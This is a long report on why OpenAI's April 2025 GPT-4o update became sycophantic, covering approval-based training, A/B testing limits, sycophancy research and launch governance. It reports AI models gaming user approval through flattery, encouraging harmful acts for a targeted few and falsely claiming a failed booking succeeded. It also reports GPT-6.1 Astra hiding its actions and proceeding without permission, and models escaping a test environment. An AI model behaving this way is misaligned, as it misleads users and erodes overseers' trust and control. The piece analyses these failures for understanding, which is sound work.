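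This training had little effect on science and reasoning scores, but it helped an anonymous prerelease version do far better than expected on LM Arena. Like the training, LM Arena and the OpenAI trials behind an internal measure called the "win rate" relied on people choosing between two replies, so the model did well on both. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that a developer could use this training method to "max out the score".

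According to the same article, training on user signals also greatly increased the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. One person who had worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump".

Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The Journal attributed this to people who had worked on the model. It did not report when staff gave the warnings, how many did so or who received them, and it quoted no documents. It is also unclear whether "unsafe" referred to flattery or something else.

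These employees objected to a training method, apparently before anyone had built HH, whereas the testers in April 2025 noticed something odd in a finished model. If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI had heard a plausible explanation for the sycophancy before it appeared. That makes the problem harder to treat as a complete surprise, though managers can't tell from a general warning about a method which update will go wrong.

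The Journal's account and OpenAI's are fairly consistent. OpenAI called the thumbs data an "additional" reward, and it seems to have been using users' choices between replies since before the launch. So in April the company probably added a second measure of approval to a model it was already training on one. This could also explain why GG, the version before HH, flattered people. The primary reward may itself have included users' choices, which would make it a weaker defence against flattery than OpenAI's description suggests.

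OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. But in a memo that month, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and wrote that the company should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The Journal reported that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

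### Why the A/B test agreed with the training

An A/B test is a useful check on training if it measures something the training did not already reward. In OpenAI's test, the clicks were the same kind of data as the new reward, and the choices between replies were the same kind as LUPO's. If HH had learned to earn more thumbs-ups by flattering people, the test would have counted the extra thumbs-ups as an improvement.

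Meta published a clear example of this overlap in May 2025, within weeks of the rollback. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then checked its predictions against live A/B tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The correlation between the predicted scores and the actual change in hearts was 0.95. A company that trains a chatbot on such a predictor can therefore expect a good A/B result on the same measure, and learns little more from getting one.

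Han and colleagues also used the predictor as a reward. They trained three versions of a Llama model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the model with a hearts weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The models' tone became more positive and "bubbly". Their helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

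When hearts were given too much weight, models also exploited the reward by repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Even the weight of 0.3 was less than a quarter of the total, so the one-third threshold in the short-story example is not a general safety limit. The researchers concluded that a developer could use the predictor to help decide on a release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Used alone, it would overvalue a positive tone.

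HH also did well on return visits, but these are only partly independent of approval. At Meta, when the thumbs-up share of a new user's feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 5% higher. For hearts, the odds were 8% higher. These are correlations, and people may well return to a chatbot because it is useful. Still, a model that gets more approval will often do better on return visits too, so the two results shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

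The clicks also come from a small and unusual sample of conversations. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, often at the end of a conversation. The hearts clustered in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. OpenAI has not published similar figures for ChatGPT, but Lambert wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

OpenAI's trial could still have revealed a model that was slow, confusing or rude, but it was badly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

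### Would a trial have found a rare harm?

The trial also averaged its results over all its users, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 0.07% of users suffer some serious harm with the old version during a trial, and the new version doubles this to 0.14%. With 100,000 users on each version, there would be about 70 cases with the old one and 140 with the new one. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 14 or 15 cases, so 70 extra would be very clear to anyone who counted the cases.

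These 70 people barely affect average approval, so their cases go unnoticed unless someone counts them separately. Even if all 70 had switched from approving of the model to disapproving, approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. If another 1,000 users had switched to approving because they liked the new version's friendlier tone, approval would have risen by a full point, more than offsetting the loss. The drop could be even smaller, because people whose delusions the model has encouraged may well give it a thumbs-up.

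A trial with 10,000 users for each version would be too small to show the difference reliably, even if someone counted the cases. It would produce about 7 cases with the old version and 14 with the new one. If the two versions were equally harmful, 21 cases would still split at least that unevenly almost one time in five, so a company could reasonably treat the result as noise. OpenAI has described its trials only as involving a small number of users, so we don't know which of these examples is closer to the test of HH.

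Counting is harder in practice, because someone has to decide what to look for and an automated system then has to find it in private conversations. If that system wrongly flags 1% of healthy users, each group of 100,000 will include about 1,000 false alarms. The difference between the groups would then typically vary by about 47 cases by chance, and the 70 real cases would no longer stand out. A company could use a better detector, have people review the flagged conversations or run a larger trial. A short trial would also miss harm that takes weeks to develop.

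Rates this low matter for a product as large as ChatGPT. It had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people. In October 2025, OpenAI said that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that the chatbot caused the illness.

### What researchers knew before April 2025

The link between approval and sycophancy was already known. By 2022, researchers had shown that language models often give answers that match a user's stated views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which Lambert called the seminal paper on the subject, found that models change correct answers when a user challenges them, and judge work more kindly if the user claims to have written it. It also found that training data can favour replies that agree with the user, even when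 they are no more truthful. Georgetown Law's brief similarly summarised the evidence as showing that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

A closer precedent appeared in November 2024, about five months before HH. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. The model started with normal safety training and at first behaved well in most of the situations they tested, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, it told users that a failed booking had succeeded, because admitting the error led to bad ratings.

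In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users would have looked fine despite the harmful responses to this small group.

The trained models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better. Adding safety data to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

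This experiment was much more extreme than anything OpenAI did. Other language models played the users, the researchers chose situations that rewarded bad behaviour, and they trained on user feedback without a strong competing reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show how likely HH was to go wrong. But it does show that a model can cause serious harm while its approval rises and its test results look clean, and OpenAI saw both of those good signs the following April.

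### Do people prefer a flattering model?

Later research with human participants has had mixed results. The largest effects come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

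Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Yet the supportive chatbot seemed to make people worse at handling the dispute. Those who talked to it felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

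Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the chatbots' instructions in the preprint of the same title. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so some of the preference for the first chatbot may have been a dislike of being condemned by the second.

Another study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral option. In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third in an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up click would not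 distinguish between these two reasons.

People seem to want flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

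Two hundred people then each discussed public policy with one version. They rated the accurate version lower for respect than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5) and found it less satisfying. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people for each version, the study could have missed small differences, and it measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Even so, the ratings did not distinguish a model that usually kept the right answer from one that almost always gave it up.

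*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a simple preference for flattery. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments, donations and public policy, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. In a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. People found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 points less likely to want it again, though the last result was statistically weak.

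Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot also improved some decisions, bringing people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together and making answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The extra sycophancy almost eliminated the first effect. So a moderately flattering model can still be helpful, and making it more flattering can remove a benefit while hardly changing its ratings.

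The studies differ partly in what they compared. People clearly preferred support to criticism, but showed little preference for more flattery from a chatbot that was already agreeable. The trial of HH was closer to a comparison between two levels of flattery, because GG flattered people too. HH may therefore have won partly for other reasons, such as better use of memory or better answers, and its extra flattery may have helped only slightly. In a trial with many users, even a small gain could have put it ahead of the other candidates. OpenAI has not published results that would separate these explanations.

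### Why the testers could see it

A user who asks for advice and then rates the reply is judging an answer about themselves. Lambert quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspected that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and picks the better reply. Every rating in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI's testers also wrote prompts, but they had less at stake in the answers, and their job was to compare the model's behaviour with the Model Spec.

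Users may not recognise flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. A user who is told once that their idea is brilliant can take it as a sincere opinion, but a tester who hears the same about most of twenty ideas has reason to doubt it. After the full release, users could make a similar comparison when they saw screenshots of the model praising other people's bad ideas as warmly as it had praised theirs.

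## Who could approve or stop a launch?

The testers who found HH, the April 2025 update, slightly off could advise OpenAI against releasing it, but no published rule let them stop it. The safety staff who wanted more time before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 had no power to stop that release either, even though OpenAI had a fairly detailed written procedure for such launches. No public source appears to name the person who approved either release.

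### The rules for a new model

Under the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the preparedness team sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The advisory group judged the evidence, and its chair sent the leadership a draft of possible next steps and copied the board. The leadership, meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them", then decided. The board could reverse the decision or order a different course.

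The advisory group could not delay a launch. OpenAI said the group had no ability to "filibuster", so the leadership could decide without it. The leadership appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board, and the chair made the final decision on what the group recommended. A member with doubts therefore had to persuade the chair, who then had to persuade Altman or his delegate. OpenAI wanted the group's recommendations to be as "non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and it regarded a pause as the last resort.

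OpenAI's leadership had to approve changes to the scorecard, so the executives who decided whether to launch a model also had the final say on whether its rating exceeded medium, the highest rating that allowed a launch.

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical case that resembles the later dispute over GPT-4o. In it, the preparedness team rates a newly trained model high for persuasion. The advisory group's chair accepts the evidence, the leadership agrees to add safeguards, and the board lets the decision stand. OpenAI approves the model for release only after its rating returns to medium in further tests. With GPT-4o, a researcher reportedly found signs of a high persuasion score when the model was already public. The framework had a fast track for urgent new information about a model's safety, but it is unclear whether anyone used it or told the board about the score.

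OpenAI's plan also required the advisory group to call for safety drills at least once a year, partly to test the organisation against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI released GPT-4o less than five months after publishing the plan, so the first drill may not have happened by then. When OpenAI revised the plan in April 2025, it gave the drills a lower priority and put more weight on continuous red teaming.

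That revision kept the same chain of command. OpenAI wrote that its leadership makes all final decisions, including "deployment go/no-go decisions", and accepts any risk that remains. OpenAI kept the sentence about filibustering but removed the line about consulting the board on the group's members. The revision explicitly lets the advisory group ask for more evidence before it recommends a release. This would have suited the reviewers who were short of time in May 2024, although the leadership could still have launched without waiting.

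Staff outside the group have limited ways to intervene. In 2023 OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible within the company, with some redactions. The revised framework lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected violation. Neither provision would have helped the testers much with HH, because a flattering tone did not violate a framework about weapons, hacking and self-improving AI.

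### The board's safety committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release, but the board formed it on 28 May 2024, fifteen days after GPT-4o launched. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the four directors leading the committee and asked it to make recommendations to the full board. On 13 May, then, only the full board could have overruled the chief executive. It is not publicly known whether the board looked at the launch beforehand.

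On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it could now delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, noted that the committee could previously only make recommendations, and that Altman was no longer a member.

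In February 2025, eleven weeks before it released HH, the April update, OpenAI restated that the committee could delay releases. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) mentions this power directly after the committee's formation in May 2024, so a quick reader could easily but wrongly think that the committee had it from the start.

The committee, a body outside the management, could in principle have stopped the April update, but it probably never considered doing so. OpenAI gave it oversight of "major model releases", and the company regarded HH as a fairly subtle improvement to an existing model. Even if the directors had received a briefing, it would have covered safety evaluations, on which HH had done well, so someone would have had to tell them about the testers' impression separately.

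The arrangement seems to have stayed in place after both episodes. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 framework for details of how the company governs deployment.

### Microsoft's joint board and the Musk trial

OpenAI also shared a review body with Microsoft, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. The two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. For each review, their teams documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The companies had put several frontier models through this process, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own products.

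No public record appears to show whether the joint board reviewed GPT-4o. A new flagship model that could hold spoken conversations seems like an obvious candidate, but its text abilities were close to GPT-4 Turbo's, so it may not have crossed a new threshold. Microsoft wrote its paper about half a year before the launch and expected the process to evolve. An update to the model's personality, such as HH, would have been even less likely to be reviewed.

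In a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Murati testified about a new model's safety review. Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a copy of The Verge's report on techyes. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. The board's name suggests that it was the one OpenAI shared with Microsoft, though the report describes it as OpenAI's own.

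Murati testified under threat of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* pointed out, so her account is stronger evidence than the earlier press reports of what seems to be the same incident. But the model was almost certainly not GPT-4o. Former board member Tasha McCauley gave similar testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, according to a news report on sarkariforms. diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* also identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

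If Murati's account is right, Altman tried to take a model out of review by saying that the lawyers had excused it, and a colleague discovered this by checking. This is relevant to the culture in which OpenAI prepared GPT-4o some months later, but it does not show who approved that launch. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and said she had asked him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her. No reported testimony from the trial appears to cover the approval of GPT-4o in May 2024 or of HH in April 2025.

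### Who decided in each case

As chief executive, Altman had the formal authority to approve GPT-4o in May 2024 or to delegate the decision. He may have delegated it to Murati. She and other leaders agreed to the fallback plan, and an unnamed source told Fortune that she refused to give the safety teams more time. But she could have done both while carrying out a decision Altman had already made. The Washington Post attributed the launch date only to "OpenAI's leaders", which could mean Altman, Murati or a larger group.

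The April 2025 decision had even less formal process. The Preparedness Framework almost certainly did not cover HH, so the Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason to advise on it, and OpenAI had published no rule on who approved personality changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not that he made the final decision. They wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes" without saying who made the decision, and OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model". Altman announced the update on X, but that does not show that he had reviewed it.

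The table separates what OpenAI has documented from what journalists have reported and what plaintiffs have alleged.

| Release | Role | Who | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Advised | The Safety Advisory Group, using the preparedness team's results | Documented |
| May 2024 | Could block | Altman or his delegate; the full board could reverse the decision | Documented |
| May 2024 | Set the date | "OpenAI's leaders", not named | Reported |
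| May 2024 | Refused more time | Murati | Reported, from one unnamed source |
| May 2024 | Overruled safety staff | Altman | Alleged, with no source given |
| May 2024 | Gave final approval | Altman or his delegate, under the framework | The rule is documented, but not who used it |
| April 2025 | Advised | Expert testers | Documented; their team's name is reported |
| April 2025 | Could block | Failed safety evaluations | Documented |
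| April 2025 | Could delay a major release | The Safety and Security Committee, with the full board | Documented, but the power may not have covered HH |
| April 2025 | Oversaw the update | Turley | Reported |
| April 2025 | Gave final approval | "We" | OpenAI documented the decision, but not who made it |

Altman could presumably have stopped HH too, since he ran the company. It is unclear whether anyone told him about the testers' doubts before the release.

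### Turley and the returning users

Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and was on the team that released ChatGPT a few months later. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and specialized in making technology people wanted to use and improving it quickly. He needed measurements to do that, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

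Some colleagues saw little point in the tracking. Turley told the Times that it was "controversial at the time", because staff were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence for tracking return visits. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A company that ignored them could ship a model that scores well on tests but that people don't want to use. Turley also had good reason to avoid a bad release, because he would have to deal with the consequences.

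The Model Behavior team thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going. A chatbot with that fault may well bring people back more often, which could make the numbers look better.

In 2020, years before GPT-4o, OpenAI staff argued over Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky to let the app use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

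The pressure to grow remained strong after HH. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This suggests that someone in his position has a hard time being the only judge of whether a popular chatbot is too agreeable, though it is not evidence that he dismissed the testers in April.

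### Should a vague objection outweigh good numbers?

Willison thought the vibe checks should have prevailed, and joked that OpenAI's description of them was more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". Lambert reached a similar view and quoted Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". Bezos's explanation, which fits HH well, is that the company has usually collected its data properly but measured the wrong thing.

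It has problems as a general rule for releases, though. A company with hundreds of millions of users can find an anecdote against any version of its product. Lambert also observed that many people at the leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from the average user's. When OpenAI made its chatbot less flattering in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. Experts and users can want different things, and the experts aren't always right about what is good for users.

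Lambert also raised the possibility that HH was a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only when people wanted to reflect on their lives or debate something. If so, a veto would have protected some users but withheld an improvement from many others. Minor oddities are also common in released models. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because of its strange behaviour, but Lambert considered the faults small.

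When testers object to an update, OpenAI's choice between delaying and cancelling it depends on how often the objections are false alarms and how long users would wait for the next update. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 27 of the 90 sound ones. Most of their 35 objections are then false alarms. OpenAI could delay the update by a week after each objection. If it cancelled the update instead, users would wait about ten weeks for the next one, since GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year.

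The table measures harm in weeks that users go without a good update. It counts one faulty release as 20 such weeks, or as 2 if the company notices the fault and rolls the model back quickly.

| Response to each objection | Cost of false alarms | Harm prevented, slow rollback | Harm prevented, quick rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay by a week | 27 | Up to 160 | Up to 16 |
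| Cancel the update | 270 | 160 | 16 |

With these numbers, cancelling is a bad policy even though the testers catch most of the faults. If the harm is large, a week's delay would be worth it even if the extra week revealed only about one fault in six. But if a quick rollback prevents most of the harm, OpenAI does better to release the update and watch what happens.

How much weight the testers' objection deserved also depends on how often they had raised false alarms. OpenAI should be able to estimate this from its records of which earlier updates testers disliked and how those updates turned out, but it has not published a count. The people in charge had some reason to discount one more objection if the testers had objected to nearly every update, but ignoring them was much harder to justify if they rarely objected.

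OpenAI withdrew HH within a few days, which is quick by most standards. That mostly fixed the problem for users who were merely annoyed, but a person who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice may suffer harm that no rollback can undo. If one in a million of 300 million users were seriously harmed in those few days, that would be 300 people.

A rollback also depends on someone noticing the fault. HH's flattery was so crude that users mocked it within hours or days, but GG's was less conspicuous, and GG had been ChatGPT's default for about four weeks without a comparable outcry. Releasing first and fixing later therefore works best for the most obvious faults. The testers' judgement is probably most valuable for the less obvious ones, which a company may otherwise leave in place for months.

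On balance, the testers should have been able to delay HH but not to cancel it. A short delay would have given them time to support their impression with examples or a simple test. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch, which, as written, goes further than a short delay.

The power to delay a release is of little use if the head of the product can end the delay at will. Someone else should have to approve the release, preferably a person whose success does not depend on how often users return. OpenAI already had a precedent in its Preparedness Framework, under which leadership receives a recommendation with reasons. The same procedure for HH would have required the testers to write down their objection and a named executive to answer it, though it might not have changed the decision.

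The staff who complained in May 2024 had a simpler request, which was more time for tests the company had already promised to run. Granting it didn't require weighing subjective impressions against measurements. A minimum testing period in the framework, binding on whoever set the launch date, would have addressed most of their complaint without giving anyone a veto.

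## Has OpenAI kept its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch?

OpenAI has kept at least part of its promise. In September 2026 it cancelled a nearly finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was too often dishonest about its own actions and went ahead with tasks without permission. But Astra had done badly in tests, while HH did well in tests and with trial users, and only the expert testers had doubts. There is no public example of OpenAI stopping a release in that situation since HH.

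### The commitments of May 2025

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems could each stop a release. It also committed to blocking launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to block its launch.

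OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt had to be to block a launch or who would give the approval. It also did not promise to tell the public when testers objected. When a release goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether the testers were satisfied or the company overruled them again. They also wouldn't hear about a model that OpenAI quietly sent back for more training because a tester disliked it, so the company may have kept its promise more often than outsiders know.

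| Commitment | Public evidence since then | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch | OpenAI publicly explained why it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, but it normally approves models in private | Outsiders can't check most releases |
| Block launches over behaviour, even on qualitative signals and against good A/B results | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but after poor test results | Partly done |
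| Add sycophancy tests to the deployment process | OpenAI sped up its work on these tests, and later published scores for the related problem of emotional reliance | At least partly done |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before launch | OpenAI planned this only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise | Too loosely worded to check |
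| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI published test scores for its October 2025 update to GPT-5, next to the older version's much worse ones | At least partly done |

An alpha phase could be useful because alpha testers know that they are testing and can explain what bothers them, whereas people in an A/B test click on replies without necessarily thinking about the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH as soon as it came out. Such users seem especially likely to volunteer for an alpha phase.

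### Tests for flattery and emotional reliance

OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests after the HH update, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. In its 2 May post, the company wrote that it was adding such tests to its deployment process.

Tests for emotional reliance took longer, and OpenAI scored GPT-5 on them only after releasing it in August 2025. The released version did poorly, and OpenAI might have had to hold it back if the tests had been ready before the launch and the company had treated a poor result as a reason to block it.

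Blocking GPT-5's launch could easily have made things worse, because users would have stayed on GPT-4o. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but did less well when users felt addicted to chatbots. Under a sensible blocking rule, OpenAI would therefore have to compare a new model with the one it would replace, as well as with a pass mark.

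Publishing a score also doesn't show that a bad one would stop a release. A test can block a launch only if the company decides what counts as failure before it sees the result. OpenAI does this for catastrophic risks in its Preparedness Framework. A similar threshold for flattery, published in advance, would be much better evidence than a good score that OpenAI had kept its promise.

### The two Astra decisions

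OpenAI held back two models in the late summer of 2026, for quite different reasons.

In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model, fearing that hackers could use it to outpace the people defending computer systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The company had recently disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the network of Hugging Face, an AI software platform. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, apparently the same model, in September, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

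This delay shows that OpenAI will postpone an important model, but not that a behaviour warning can make it do so. The company was concerned about what hackers might do with Astra. Cybersecurity had been in the Preparedness Framework since 2023, so OpenAI could have made the same decision without its May 2025 promise.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September is much better evidence. Zeff (2026) reported in a Wall Street Journal exclusive, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that OpenAI had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead.

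Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the news came out the day before the company's annual developer conference.

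Deception was one of the behaviours that OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch. This time, after researchers raised concerns, OpenAI gave up both the launch date and the model. In May 2024, by contrast, safety staff reportedly asked for more time and were told that the date could not change.

Still, this decision was easier than the one about HH. The researchers had poor results on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, so they didn't have to rely on an impression. No report mentions a user trial that favoured the model. The danger was also easier to imagine, and after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a model that overstepped its instructions more than the previous one. Customers also already had GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old.

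### Pressure to win users back

OpenAI has had strong commercial reasons to release models that people like. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 to increase daily users by 5%, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

OpenAI had reason from its own research to be careful with that goal. In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more. OpenAI could also add daily users by attracting new people instead of keeping existing ones talking for longer, but a warmer model is a tempting way to get more people to come back every day.

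Altman also relaxed some of the company's restrictions on ChatGPT that month, writing that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This is reasonable, because it gives warmth to people who want it without imposing it on everyone, but some who choose the friendliest setting may be the people it suits least.

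On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he asked them to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. This was probably the same memo in which he asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

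Neither alarm shows that OpenAI broke its promise, because no published report connects them to a release that testers had opposed. But they do show the commercial pressure that a tester with a vague objection would face. Holding back a model that users like hurts a company with a growth target, especially when the company feels it is losing to competitors.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o after HH also shows how hard it is to withdraw a model that people like. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut GPT-4o down. Users protested, and within days Altman said that paying customers could keep it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. He said the company would watch how many people used the model to decide when to retire it.

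In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The real number may well have been higher, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

Altman had therefore made the model's retirement depend on its popularity, not its behaviour. OpenAI kept selling access to a model known for flattery for about six months after it had a replacement that flattered users less. Keeping it available had some merit, since the remaining users had chosen GPT-4o deliberately, and the psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Fortune that some could grieve for it as they would for a friend.

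OpenAI did not break its promise by keeping GPT-4o, because the promise covers launches and not models already in use. But the protests strengthen the case for blocking models with behaviour problems before launch, when nobody outside the company has become attached to their personalities. Once people depend on a model, OpenAI has to choose between leaving a fault in place and upsetting them.

### David Robinson's criticism

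David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026, five days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, he announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay that called the company's culture "broken".

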